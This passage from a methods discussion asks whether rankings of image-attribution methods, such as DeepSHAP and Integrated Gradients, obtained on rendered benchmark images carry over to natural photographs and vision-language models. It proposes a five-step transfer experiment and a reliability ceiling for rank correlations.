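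Zhang and colleagues checked whether the weaknesses they had found in attribution methods using their colour-counting network also appeared with a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. DeepSHAP again gave positive and negative scores to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and Integrated Gradients again changed with the baseline. However, this evidence comes from example heatmaps, and nobody knows which pixels the VGG16 used.

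FunnyBirds, LATEC and the ImageNet patch test show that researchers can run these comparisons on transformers, but they do not show that a ranking on rendered images predicts the ranking on photographs. There is even less evidence for vision-language models, which take images and text together. *DocXEval* measures how well metrics agree on document models, not whether results on constructed images carry over to real ones. Vision-language models also answer in sentences, so a researcher has to decide which word of the answer the heatmap should explain.

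### An experiment that would test transfer

A direct test would put the same architectures and methods through all four kinds of check, on images that become more natural one step at a time:

1. **Prepare four sets of images:** rendered birds, photographs with reassigned labels and a planted watermark, mosaics of photographs, and ordinary photographs with outlined objects.
2. **Use the same architectures throughout:** two convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a vision-language model. Start each from the same pre-trained weights and fine-tune it where the task requires.
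3. **Fix the settings of about twenty attribution methods on separate images.** Include an edge detector and a uniform heatmap, and score every heatmap both at its original resolution and on a shared coarse grid.
4. **Run all the checks.** Ask people to choose the better of two heatmaps without telling them which methods produced them. Calculate scores against the outlines and against the constructed masks. Run deletion, insertion and the patch test on every set, with the same way of filling gaps.
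5. **Repeat each ranking on two halves of the images** to see how reliable it is.

The last step matters because two unreliable rankings can't correlate strongly, even if they measure the same thing. If the two halves agree at r₁ for one test and r₂ for the other, the highest correlation to expect between half-sized rankings is about

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the highest possible correlation is 0.63. A measured correlation of 0.47 would be three quarters of that, a sign of fairly good agreement.

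The watermarked photographs are the most important step because they look natural but still have a known answer. If the ranking on birds also holds on them, rendered images are a useful guide, at least for local cues. If it holds for the convolutional networks but not for the transformer, developers should test each architecture separately. If the rankings change only when every heatmap keeps its original resolution, the cause is the coarseness of the heatmaps, not the move to photographs.

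On ordinary photographs, the experiment can only compare the checks with one another. If the patch test agrees with the watermark ranking but the outlines don't, the classifier probably uses context outside the outlines. Deleting the background and the object in turn would test that explanation.
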